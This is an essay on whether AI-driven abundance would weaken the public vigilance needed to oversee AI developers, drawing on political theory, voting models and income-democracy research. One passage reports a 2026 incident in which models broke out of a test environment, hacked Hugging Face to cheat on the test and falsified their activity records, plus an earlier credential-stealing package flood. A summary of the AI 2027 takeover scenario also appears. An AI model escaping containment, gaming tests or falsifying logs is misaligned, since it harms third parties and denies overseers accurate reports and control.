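# Does material abundance erode the political vigilance needed to oversee AI?

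## What political vigilance is and how it reaches AI developers

Political vigilance is citizens' attention to what the powerful do and their readiness to act on it by voting, complaining, organising or protesting. Democracies rely on it to keep officials in check and, through officials, companies. Some of the companies that now matter most are developers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose systems may come to do much of today's paid work. If this raised most people's incomes a good deal, cut the working week to three days, and made medical care better and cheaper, would they still press for control of the firms behind it?

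No society has lived through that, so the evidence has to come from smaller changes, such as households receiving money or industries booming. Using this evidence requires careful definitions, because "comfortable people stop paying attention" can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false.

### The parts of vigilance

Vigilance has four parts that researchers can measure separately. Attention is whether people follow what officials and companies do; surveys measure this with questions about news habits or political knowledge. Distrust is the belief that institutions may act badly unless someone watches them. Participation covers voting, contacting officials, attending meetings, donating, campaigning and protesting. Willingness to punish is whether people will withdraw support from someone who has behaved badly, even when they lose something by doing so.

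People often show one part of political vigilance without the others. A retired man may read the news for three hours a day and never write to anyone about it. Someone else may stay home on election day because they distrust every politician. A third person may know all about a scandal and forgive it because wages are up.

Turnout is the usual measure of civic health, mostly because states already count votes and have long records of them. But it measures only participation, and only one form of it. A person who votes from habit counts the same as a person who has studied each candidate's record on AI. Elections are also rare. Andrew Sorota, who works on AI and democratic innovation, describes a "paradigm of deference" (Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*) in which citizens state their preferences every few years and leave the decisions in between to officials, regulators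 and experts. Turnout could hold steady for decades while everything citizens do between elections declined.

Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that, in recent theory, a sensible voter's willingness to punish an incumbent depends on whether the challenger would probably do better, since no vote can undo a past misdeed. A voter in a boom could therefore notice a failure, disapprove of it and still back the government, because she credits it with the boom and expects worse from the other side. She would look complacent in the election returns, though her attention and distrust may be intact.

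### What counts as abundance

Material abundance here means a large and lasting rise in income, free time or welfare for most people. Growth in total output is not enough, because an AI-driven boom could make shareholders very rich and leave most households about where they were. Researchers would learn little from such a boom about how comfort affects citizens.

Income, free time and welfare could also have opposing effects on political vigilance. Money lets people donate to campaigns, and free time lets them attend council meetings, but better health care might remove the grievance that would have led them to attend.

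How high living standards are, how fast they rose and where the gain came from also matter. Comparisons of rich and poor countries concern the level of income and mostly pick up differences that took generations to form, whereas studies of lottery winners concern a sudden change. For AI, the source may matter most. The same $20,000 a year could reach a household as wages, as a government benefit or as a dividend from a publicly owned fund that holds shares in AI companies. Someone who earns the money and pays tax on it has a reason to ask what the state does with the tax, while someone who receives the dividend has a reason to want the AI companies to prosper. Applying evidence about one of these cases to another requires an argument for why it applies.

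### From the citizen to the developer

An ordinary citizen has almost no direct influence over an AI company. Citizens act mainly by electing legislators, who write laws and fund regulators, who in turn inspect companies and penalise them. Journalists, courts and protesters also play a part, and they can sometimes bypass legislators and regulators, as when a newspaper publishes a leaked document or an injured person sues. Democratic oversight of AI developers means all the ways voters, through legislatures, regulators, courts and the press, can inspect, constrain and sanction the companies that build advanced AI.

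Political scientists treat each link as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and may have to answer for it. The agent nearly always knows more. Cameron and Gordon observe that few citizens have time to research how their member of Congress voted, and fewer still could judge whether a given law left them better off. Voters also have a reason to free-ride, because everyone benefits when other voters inform themselves. With AI, the knowledge gap repeats at every link, since the regulator knows less than the company, the legislator less than the regulator, and the voter less than the legislator.

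Giving voters more information can backfire. Cameron and Gordon note that when voters can see what a politician does but not the results, she has a reason to take popular steps that she knows will not work. A law that sounds tough on AI but changes nothing inside the companies would be one such step.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) give the best-known explanation of how oversight can work when nearly everyone at the top of the chain is ignorant and busy. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* responds to scholars who thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies, and it distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations on its own initiative by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let other people complain, and it steps in when they do. Patrols take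 a lot of effort and mostly find nothing, while alarms shift the work of watching to people with a reason to do it. A Congress that seems idle may therefore be waiting for complaints, and an agency may behave because it expects someone to complain if it doesn't.

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold applied the idea to elections. Legislators know that activists and rival candidates search their records for anything they can use against them, so they avoid votes that would anger people if they heard about them. Arnold concluded that even inattentive citizens control their legislators in this way.

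If Arnold is right, a fall in everyday attention need not mean a fall in control, because a few activists, journalists and rivals can watch on everyone's behalf. But the public must still respond when they raise the alarm. Abundance might therefore do limited damage if it only reduced attention, but if it made the public unwilling to punish, raising the alarm would no longer carry a threat.

Cameron and Gordon describe several weaknesses of alarms. The economist Canice Prendergast showed that an agency's clients complain when it wrongly denies them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. Users of an AI product will likewise protest when it refuses a request, but seldom when it helps them with something it shouldn't. Work on dissenting judges suggests that people get ignored if they raise alarms too often. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis, a rival candidate's warning is highly informative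 only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician calls it fake and many people disregard it. Claims about a system inside a private company are extremely hard to check.

### The rules in late 2026, and an incident

Both forms of oversight appear in the law on AI developers, and the European Union has gone further in combining them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to carry out patrols by demanding documents from the developers of the most advanced models and evaluating those models, to which it can request access. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also has alarms in the form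 of a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports their opening in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from three states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report certain incidents. New York's, signed in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 by requiring developers to hire independent auditors. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction required this at the time.

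The federal government has relied on the executive branch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of these regimes, describes an executive order of June 2026 under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, so federal oversight has not been entirely voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that by mid-October the administration had still not published the resulting framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Voters can hardly follow this kind of oversight even if they want to. In Congress, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

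An incident in July 2026 illustrates what there is to oversee. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models in a closed environment. The models broke out, used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. According to LawAI's legal analysis of the case, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 1,200 AI agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part in the breakout, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents falsified the records of what they had done. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

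OpenAI disclosed all this to the public and to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required it to. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, which lawyers tend to read as physical damage. The Commission reads the definition more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its reading does not bind the companies. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. California's law is narrower still on this point, requiring a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. LawAI notes that the state publishes only an annual aggregate of the reports it receives.

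A reporting duty of this sort is an unusual fire alarm, because the company under supervision has to ring it. People would not have noticed the July incident in their daily lives, whether their households were doing well or badly out of AI. Whatever effect abundance has on vigilance, the public depends on others to find out that such an incident has happened.

### How researchers test for cause and effect

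A survey finding that people with high incomes vote more than people with low incomes would not show that money makes people vote. High earners also tend to be older and to have more schooling, and either could be the reason. Much of the research on abundance and politics tries to get around this problem, and three methods come up repeatedly.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign a benefit at random. They might recruit 2,000 volunteers, pay half of them $1,000 a month and ask everyone three years later how often they had contacted an official. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should start out alike, on average, in traits such as age, schooling and temperament. If the two halves' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the money is the likely cause.

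A natural experiment applies the same logic to an event that the researchers did not arrange, such as a lottery win or an oil discovery in one county but not the next. The argument depends on the claim that the people who gained and those who didn't were similar beforehand, which is what critics usually dispute.

Difference-in-differences is a way of coping when the two groups were not quite similar. Take two invented towns. In the first, 10% of adults attend council meetings, and after the town starts paying a dividend the figure drops to 8%. In the second, which pays nothing, attendance goes from 12% to 13% over the same years. The estimated effect of the dividend is the change in the first town minus the change in the second:

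(8 − 10) − (13 − 12) = −3 percentage points.

The method subtracts out the starting gap in attendance between the towns. But it assumes that attendance in both would have changed by the same amount without the dividend, which nobody can observe directly.

All three methods compare people who gained with people who didn't, a limitation that matters a lot for AI. Someone who wins money in a trial gets richer and also moves up relative to their neighbours, whereas in a general abundance the neighbours would get richer too. Parties, newspapers and employers would also adapt. Difference-in-differences subtracts changes common to both groups, so it can't measure the effect of a change that reaches the whole of society.

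### Three views

Views on how abundance affects political vigilance fall roughly into three camps. The comfort view is that people who live well stop watching those in power, because they have little to complain about and more enjoyable things to do. The prosperity view is that people who no longer worry about food and rent become more demanding and expect a say in how they are governed. The leverage view is that people may watch as closely as ever but lose the power to act, because a state that can fund itself from AI revenue no longer needs their work or taxes.

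The comfort and prosperity views make opposite predictions about attention and participation, so studies of income and leisure bear on them fairly directly. The leverage view is harder to test that way, because a survey could find all four parts of vigilance strong in a country where people in power had no need to respond to the public.

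## The view that comfort makes citizens stop watching

The worry that comfortable people neglect politics is much older than AI. Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born French writer and politician, gave the classic statement of it in an 1819 Paris lecture, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. France had an elected parliament again after the Revolution and Napoleon, and Constant asked what kind of freedom a commercial society could sustain.

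Constant argued that citizens of the ancient republics thought of liberty as a direct share in power. They voted on laws, judged their magistrates and decided on war and peace. Modern people think of it mainly as freedom to work, trade, worship and enjoy themselves without interference. He gave several reasons for the change. In a large country, one citizen's influence is too small to notice, so exercising it brings little pleasure. Commerce keeps people busy, and progress has multiplied the ways of being happy in private. The ancients also had slaves to do their work. Constant thought that without slaves, 20,000 Athenians could never have spent every day debating in the public square.

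Constant thought modern liberty suited modern people, but he feared that, absorbed in private enjoyment, they might surrender their right to share in political power "too easily". Rulers would encourage this by offering to take charge of everyone's happiness and to spare people every trouble "except those of obeying and paying". Constant argued that private pleasures are only as safe as the political rights that protect them. He compared someone who gives up those rights to a man who lives on the first floor and doesn't care if the house stands on sand.

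Constant didn't believe that wealth always has this effect. He observed that rich men who hire stewards watch them closely, unless they are idiots, and he wanted voters to watch their representatives in the same way. He also expected modern people to defend their private liberty, if anyone attacked it, with more skill and persistence than the ancients had. But he feared they would neglect the safeguards that matter before anything has gone wrong. By this reasoning, people might fight hard if an AI company leaked their medical records, yet take no interest in whether the law makes it report its failures. Constant blamed neglect partly on a lack of leisure, but that explanation would not apply if AI did most of the work and gave people the free time that slavery gave the Athenians.

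### Tocqueville's mild despotism

In *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who had travelled in the United States, described a dangerous period that comes when a people's taste for comfort grows faster than their education and their experience of free institutions. Citizens then resent political duties for taking time from business. Nobody has to take their rights by force, because "they themselves willingly loosen their hold". If an ambitious man seizes power and looks after the country's prosperity for a while, "no more will be demanded of him", except that he keep order. Tocqueville thought people who love comfort notice that political turmoil disturbs it before they notice that freedom protects it.

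The people in this account neglect politics because they are anxious to make a fortune, not because they already have one. The argument therefore applies more directly to an AI boom in which everyone is trying to get rich than to a settled abundance in which people have stopped trying.

The same chapter explains why the Americans had so far escaped this. They pursued money as eagerly as anyone but also threw themselves into public affairs, sometimes switching between the two from one minute to the next. Tocqueville thought self-interest kept them involved, because they believed freedom was the best safeguard of their welfare. The American case shows that love of comfort need not end vigilance if citizens see a connection between their own prosperity and how the country is run. A dividend from AI companies that arrived every month, whoever was in office, could make that connection harder to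 see.

Later in the book, Tocqueville imagined where a people who lost sight of it might end up. They would live under a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would see to their security, arrange their pleasures, manage their affairs and keep them in permanent childhood. Elections could continue, but citizens would leave their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then go back to it. He expected people who no longer ran their own small affairs to gradually lose the ability to choose well in large ones. This decline would not show up in turnout figures. But Tocqueville was making a prediction, and he wrote that his contemporaries would find no earlier example of such a regime.

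Two writers shifted the emphasis from comfort to distraction. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) depicts a society that keeps its people docile with drugs and entertainment. The critic Neil Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television had turned American public affairs into entertainment.

### Hirschman's cycle

If comfort does draw people away from politics, the effect may wear off. In *Shifting Involvements* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that societies swing between private and public life because each disappoints them in turn.

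*Private-Public Cycle* (Emery and Liu) reconstructs the book's argument, which starts from a distinction between pleasure and comfort. Pleasure is the experience of moving from discomfort to comfort, and it fades once comfort is reached. A new car is exciting for some weeks, then becomes a way of getting to work. Services, by contrast, disappoint because they often fail to do what people paid for, as when a doctor cannot cure a patient. As these disappointments build up, people begin to doubt that buying things will make them happy. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) argued that this doubt can go deep because the contented homeowner of the 1950s was also trying to live a version of the American dream. When his gadgets stopped pleasing him, he could lose faith in the dream as well.

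Some event then draws such people into politics, where they meet new frustrations. Campaigning takes far more evenings than they expected, voting gives them too little to do, and corruption disgusts them, so they eventually return to private life. Hirschman had in mind Americans' focus on private life in the 1950s, their turn to politics in the 1960s and their return to private life in the 1970s.

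On this theory, a comfortable public would grow restless on its own. The evidence for it is thin. Jon Elster, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, was unimpressed by the theory of cycles and called the evidence "too scanty". Emery and Liu built a computer simulation that produced the swings and compared it with US turnout data. But they had written the theory's assumptions into the simulation, so their result mostly shows that the theory is internally consistent.

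AI might also weaken the cycle by making entertainment less disappointing. Hirschman thought that things people use up as they enjoy them, such as a meal or a night at the opera, are much less likely to disappoint than cars and washing machines. Entertainment that an AI system makes afresh each evening is closer to the opera. The cycle might also be too slow. Emery and Liu put it at roughly twenty years, and a public that returned to politics after ten years away might find that companies and governments had already settled how to control AI.

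### Four ways comfort could reduce vigilance

These writers run together several mechanisms that would do different kinds of damage and need different remedies.

On this view, one reason comfortable citizens stop watching is satisfaction. People who see nothing wrong stop following what officials and companies do, and probably distrust them less, but both attention and distrust should recover when something visibly goes wrong. People can be patient even before they have gained anything themselves. Hirschman called this the tunnel effect, after drivers stuck in one lane of a tunnel who put up with the jam because the next lane has started to move. If an AI-driven boom at first enriched only shareholders, other households might wait quietly for their turn, though Hirschman warned that such patience runs out.

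Comfort may also lead to substitution, in which people replace political participation with other activities. Someone may distrust AI companies and know a good deal about them, yet skip a public hearing to do something more enjoyable that evening. Voting takes little time, so one would expect it to decline less than attendance at meetings. A shorter hearing might bring this person back even if a scandal did not.

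Gratitude can make voters less willing to punish those they credit for their prosperity. A voter may forgive a government that she credits with the boom, and if she credits the AI companies, she may resent anyone who tries to supervise them. If she thinks she earned the money herself, gratitude has no such effect.

The last mechanism is fear of stopping the source of wealth. People may follow the news closely and think the developers reckless, yet oppose a strict law because it might end the boom. Tocqueville's citizens, who would throw away their freedom at the first disturbance, reason similarly. A survey that asked only about attention and distrust would rate this public as vigilant.

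### What a richer citizen has to lose

A formula from the study of elections helps to show where each mechanism acts. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, wrote the reward a person gets from voting as

R = pB − C + D

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is how much better off she will be if her side wins, C is the time and trouble of voting, and D is the satisfaction of doing her duty. She votes if R is above zero. In a national election p is so small that pB is almost zero, so only D can explain why millions of people vote. In 2006 Ordeshook recalled the charge that D made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology, since one can justify any act by adding a taste for it. He and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond to how close an election is.

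The formula still helps sort out the comfort view. Satisfaction lowers B, because a voter who sees no problem expects little from solving it. Substitution raises C. Gratitude lowers B or makes it negative, and fear does the same when voters associate a large possible loss with the side that wants more regulation. Tocqueville's worry about lost habits mostly concerns D.

Hirschman objected to treating the effort of political participation only as a burden. In a later article on the ideas in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that striving for the public happiness "cannot be neatly separated from possessing it", so taking part can be a benefit in itself. If so, people with free time might take up politics because they enjoy it. Elster accepted that people often enjoy political participation, but argued that the enjoyment depends on believing in the goal. If he is right, free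 time alone would not lead many people to volunteer to scrutinise AI companies.

How abundance changes B depends on the size of the threat. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more she has, and a simple way to write this is to measure her wellbeing by the natural logarithm of her income. The cost of a loss is then the logarithm of her income before it minus the logarithm of her income after it. For two people, one on $50,000 a year and one on $150,000, the costs are:

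| Loss | Cost at $50,000 | Cost at $150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 10% of income | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Everything above $10,000 | 1.61 | 2.71 |

The $1,000 loss hurts the richer person about a third as much. Suppose a complaint to a regulator takes an hour and has a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the loss. If both people work 2,000 hours a year, an hour's pay is the same fraction of income for each, and giving it up costs each of them about 0.0005. The poorer person expects to gain 0.020 ÷ 20 = 0.001 from complaining, twice the cost. The richer person expects to gain about 0.0003, which is less than the cost, so, duty aside, only the poorer person complains.

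With a 10% loss the difference disappears, and with a collapse to $10,000 it reverses. The reversal holds on any scale where more income is better, not just a logarithmic one, because falling to a given level is worse for someone who starts higher. A rich society therefore has more reason than a poor one to guard against a collapse, though less reason to guard against small fixed losses.

This affects what people do only if they see the danger. On these figures, a one-in-400 chance of falling to $10,000 should matter as much to the richer person as the certain loss of $1,000. For the poorer person, the chance would have to be about one in 80. So the richer person has reason to care about more remote dangers, but if she puts the chance at zero, the 2.71 has no effect on her. The breakout of OpenAI's models in July 2026 cost most households nothing. It mattered to a voter almost entirely as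 evidence about larger failures, which she would have to work out herself or hear about from someone she believed.

A comfortable citizen might also misjudge where the danger lies. Abundance gives people more to lose, so someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI system could ruin her has a strong motive to support regulation, and someone who thinks regulation could end the boom has an equally strong motive to oppose it.

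### Who applies the view to AI

Few people writing about AI make the full argument that rising living standards make the public less attentive, which in turn weakens control of AI developers. Most address only one part of it.

The fullest application of Tocqueville is *Greatness and the Machine* (2026), by Cosmos Institute, a group that funds AI projects and runs fellowships. It warns that people could become so comfortable that they have no will left for a tyrant to break. But this comfort comes mainly from handing over mental effort. The main example is Elena, an imaginary journalist who first has an AI assistant summarise documents and ends up following story ideas it has chosen for her. She need not be any richer for this to happen. The institute looks for the remedy in habits and better-designed tools, because it believes a law cannot restore the habit of self-government once people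 have lost it.

Tocqueville put more faith in institutions than this suggests. In the chapter after his account of mild despotism, he recommended elected local officers, strong private associations, a free press and courts with wide powers. He also thought a democratic government should be active and powerful, so long as something stopped it from abusing its strength. That view fits poorly with how another recent admirer, the US advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, uses his work. Its *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* compares an OpenAI policy paper, which proposes redistribution and a larger safety net, to his soft despotism. This comparison casts the state as the despot, but the state would also have to supervise OpenAI.

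The best-known near-future fiction about a contented public is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025 with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. In one of its two endings, AI systems manage the economy so well by 2028 that people are "happy to be replaced". By late 2029 most people live on a luxurious basic income, and most choose "hyper-entertainment" over posting angry complaints that nobody reads. Their trust grows with every week that passes without disaster, until the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

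In *AI 2027*, comfort comes too late to be the main cause of the catastrophe. *AI 2027* dates the last plausible chance of human control to December 2027, before the basic income and most of the other benefits arrive. Two months earlier, the public is hostile, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to carry on. In the other ending, public pressure helps swing the vote the other way. Complacency does some of the damage in the first ending, where people dismiss new warnings because earlier ones came to nothing. But by 2029 the AI has also captured the political institutions, so even an alert public could have done little, which is closer to the leverage view.

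*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) is a story written in response to *AI 2027*, without superintelligent machines. It ends with humanity going "gently", and it borrows a line from the film *Network*: "All necessities provided. All anxieties tranquilized. All boredom amused." One reader found this implausible because any group that decided to have many children would keep growing, but that objection is about population and does not dispute that the public would be tranquil.

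In their best-known slogans, AI developers promise abundance but don't describe how the people who receive it would behave as citizens. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, quotes two: Anthropic's "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and OpenAI's "intelligence too cheap to meter". The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, grants that AI might bring a superabundant world of unprecedented freedom, but he locates the threat to democracy in economic concentration.

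In *The AI Bargain*, Graeff (2026) fears that people will adapt to AI unless some "cataclysmic failure" shakes them out of their complacency. This assumes that people stay quiet because they are satisfied. If they stay quiet because they fear for their incomes, a disaster might make them more protective of the industry.

Others deny that the public is complacent. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Compact, takes Americans' widespread mistrust of AI as proof that they have kept their "spirit of liberty". But these Americans have not yet received the abundance that is supposed to erode their mistrust.

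## The view that prosperity makes citizens more demanding

The opposite prediction is that people who mistrust AI companies today would press them harder once they had money and security. The academic version of this argument began with the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who compared countries in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He argued that industry, cities, wealth and education grow together so closely that they amount to one common factor, and that democracy tends to accompany it. Political scientists call this modernisation theory. Lipset described a tendency, so a single poor democracy or rich dictatorship doesn't refute him. To explain what richer citizens do differently, later researchers proposed that they are better able to take part in politics and want different things from it.

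### Time, money and civic skills

The best-known account of people's ability to participate in politics is the resource model in *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995), where SES stands for socioeconomic status. The model holds that participation takes time, money and civic skills (the ability to communicate and organise). People acquire some of these skills early in life and develop others as adults at work, in associations and in churches and synagogues. *Beyond SES* found that the three resources had powerful effects on participation.

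AI could give people more time and money but remove work as a place to practise civic skills. An office worker who chairs meetings and writes to difficult clients is practising skills she could use to organise her neighbours against a data centre. If AI replaces her and she lives on a dividend, she will have more free time but lose that practice, unless a club or church provides it. Experiments that give people cash can test the effect of money, but not the effect of losing this practice.

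The effect of money on political participation may also depend mostly on how much other people have. A comparison of US surveys from 1959, 1967, 1990 and 2008, published by the Social Science Research Council, found that participation beyond voting was unequal in all four years. Average incomes more than doubled over that half-century. If people became politically active once they reached a certain absolute income, the gap should have narrowed as poorer Americans passed it, although their incomes grew more slowly than the average after the 1970s.

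### What secure people want

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from the 1970s onwards that people who grow up taking survival for granted care less about order and prices, and more about free expression, the environment and having a say. He called these values postmaterialist. In the standard survey question, people pick their country's most important goals from a short list. Those who pick keeping order and fighting inflation count as materialists, and those who pick free speech and more say in government decisions count as postmaterialists.

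*Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (Inglehart and Norris, 2017) describes the main evidence, from interviews with several hundred thousand people in six West European countries between 1970 and 2008. Younger generations were more postmaterialist than older ones throughout. After almost forty years, each generation was still about as postmaterialist as at the start, so people had not become more materialist as they aged. Recessions made every generation more materialist for a while, and recoveries reversed the change.

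If this is right, most of the effect of abundance arrives late. Inglehart and Norris date the political impact of the postwar generation to around 1968, more than twenty years after the war. A child who was ten when AI made her family secure in 2030 would be thirty in 2050. Her parents might change their priorities sooner, as adults did in past recoveries, but another downturn could reverse the change.

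Inglehart and Christian Welzel later broadened postmaterialism into "self-expression values", which also include tolerance and personal autonomy. In *Global Cultural Patterns* (2018), Inglehart reports that differences in values between countries are large, lasting and closely linked to economic development. Much of the data comes from the World Values Survey, which has covered 120 countries in seven waves since 1981, according to King's College London's *Democracy in theory and practice* (2023).

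People's behaviour seems to have changed as well. *Trends in political action* (Inglehart and Catterberg, 2002) compared a 1974 survey with four waves of the World Values Survey and found that petitions and protest had spread in advanced industrial societies, as researchers had predicted in 1979. *The Individual–Institutional Nexus of Protest Behaviour* (Dalton, Van Sickle and Weldon, 2009) compared countries in the 1999–2002 wave and found that economic and political development significantly affected how much people protested. Voxdash's tabulation on petitions shows that 28.6% of respondents in the survey's third wave, in the 1990s, had signed one. Its tabulation on demonstrations shows that 15.2% had attended a lawful one and 47.5% said they never would. These figures pool rich and poor countries, so they don't show a trend.

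The upward trend in protest may be overstated. The survey records whether people have ever done these things, so a man who signed one petition in 1985 still counts as a petitioner decades later. It also misses most ordinary strikes, which have become much rarer in Britain and many other countries since the 1980s. A count that included them might show much less growth in protest, or none.

### Assertive citizens

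Pippa Norris calls people who believe in democracy but doubt the institutions meant to deliver it "critical citizens". They would be well suited to overseeing AI developers, since they distrust the powerful without giving up on politics. Russell Dalton and Welzel make a similar case for "assertive" citizens. They contrast them with the "allegiant" citizens whom political scientists of the 1960s admired for being trusting and law-abiding and for seldom doing more than voting.

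Welzel and Dalton (2016), in *Cultural change in Asia and beyond*, scored 106 societies on assertiveness and allegiance, using nine survey questions for each. They then compared each country's earliest and latest surveys. Assertiveness had risen more in countries with a longer gap between surveys, and the length of the gap accounted for about 40% of the variation between countries. It accounted for none of the variation in allegiance. The two scores were also uncorrelated. Scandinavians score high on both, while the French are assertive but not allegiant, so a rich public is not necessarily distrustful. Trust is also not always a good sign. The Vietnamese express more trust in their government than the Swedes do in theirs, which Welzel and Dalton attribute partly to autocrats shaping and repressing opinion.

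But the assertiveness score is a poor measure of political vigilance. Three of its nine questions ask about abortion, divorce and homosexuality, and three more ask about women's equality. Only the last three concern power, asking whether people want more say locally, more say nationally, and free speech. Interest in politics, the closest measure of attention in either list, counts towards allegiance. Someone could therefore score high on assertiveness without ever having thought about what regulators do. The confidence questions cover only the courts, the police and the army, so they don't measure whether people have lost faith in parliaments and parties, which matter more to Norris's argument.

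Welzel and Dalton also tested whether assertive publics get more accountable governments, as measured by a World Bank index. The coefficient on assertiveness was 1.50 in their simplest model. It fell to 0.57 when they controlled for factors such as the size of the knowledge economy and the length of a country's democratic tradition, and to 0.29 when they instead controlled for the government's accountability in 1995. The last figure is still statistically significant, and they take it as evidence that assertive citizens improve government. But the surveys date from 1995 to 2012, so in a country surveyed in 2010, fifteen years of better government could have made people more assertive.

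### Do countries become more democratic as they grow richer?

If prosperity makes people demand a say, then countries that get richer should tend to become more democratic. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested this on 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, using a democracy score that runs from 0 to 1. Leaving aside some optional controls, their model is

d(i,t) = α·d(i,t−1) + γ·y(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i,t)

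Here d(i,t) is the democracy score of country i in year t, and d(i,t−1) is its score five years earlier. y(i,t−1) is the logarithm of income per person five years earlier, and γ measures the effect of income. μ(t) captures changes that affect the whole world, δ(i) captures the country's fixed characteristics, such as its colonial past, and u(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. Earlier studies left out δ(i), so they were in effect comparing the United States with Colombia, whereas the theory is about whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer.

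Without δ(i), Acemoglu and colleagues estimated γ at 0.072. At that value, doubling a country's income would raise its democracy score by about 0.05 after five years and, because past scores affect later ones, by about 0.17 eventually. For comparison, the United States scored 0.5 higher than Colombia. With δ(i), the estimate of γ fell to 0.010 and the eventual gain to about 0.01. The standard error of this second estimate was 0.035, so values of γ from about −0.06 to 0.08 are plausible. That range just includes 0.072, so this result alone doesn't rule out the original estimate.

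Their other tests also support the finding. Several alternative methods gave negative estimates of income's effect on democracy. They also used past savings rates and the incomes of a country's trading partners to identify changes in income that its own politics had probably not caused, and again found no sign that income promoted democracy. They argue that the correlation exists because, over the past 500 years, some societies took paths that led to both prosperity and democracy, while others took paths that led to neither.

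Other researchers object to the method and the period. A working paper from the Kiel Institute, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that the approach was bound to produce insignificant results and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect of income on democracy. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries, and among the former colonies. In *Democracy, Development and the International System*, Boix (2011) went back to the early nineteenth century, still controlled for fixed differences between countries, and found that development mattered.

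The reply most relevant to AI comes from *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman, 2019), which found that income mattered little to whether a dictatorship would move toward democracy in the next year, but a lot over twenty years. The paper used data going back to 1820 and also controlled for fixed differences between countries. A dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person was an estimated 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to start holding at least minimally competitive elections within twenty years. Treisman thinks development makes a country ready for democracy, but that the change usually comes only when something dislodges the leader.

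He also distinguishes high income, which makes dictatorships fragile, from fast growth, which strengthens them by pleasing the public and filling the treasury. Indonesia's income per person tripled under Suharto, whose rule looked as steady as ever in 1996. Two years later, after a sharp economic shock, protesters forced him out. If democracies behave similarly, the comfort view might hold during an AI boom and the prosperity view in the decades after it.

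On balance, the replies make a good case that income and democracy are linked over decades. But nearly all of this evidence is about whether countries become or remain democracies. The richest democracies already score at or near the top of the democracy scale, so further growth can't raise their scores much, even if their citizens become far more watchful. Treisman estimates that a democracy's chance of surviving another twenty years rises from around zero to near certainty as income per person goes from $2,000 to $10,000. The countries where most leading AI developers are based, including China, passed $10,000 long ago.

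### Money, or what used to come with it

Treisman doubts that income is the main cause, and uses it as a convenient proxy for other aspects of development. He cites an estimate by Murtin and Wacziarg that the spread of primary schooling produced half of the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000. Schools teach people to argue and organise, and literate people buy newspapers. Inglehart and Welzel put more weight on work, arguing that people whose jobs require judgement and initiative come to expect the same freedom in politics.

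The Gulf monarchies are the closest thing to a test of wealth without the social changes that usually come with it. Oil has made them extremely rich, but education levels are low for their income, relatively few women have joined the workforce, and citizens depend on the state for benefits. They have stayed authoritarian. Treisman concludes that they "have grown rich without modernizing".

This is a problem for the view that AI will produce demanding citizens. A rich country that adopted AI would keep its schools and elections, so it would not quickly become like Kuwait. But if jobs that require judgement help make people assertive, AI that did those jobs would remove one cause of assertiveness while supplying the income. Children might also study less if they never expected to need a career. Later generations would then not learn to speak up at work, and surveys might not detect the change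 for twenty years.

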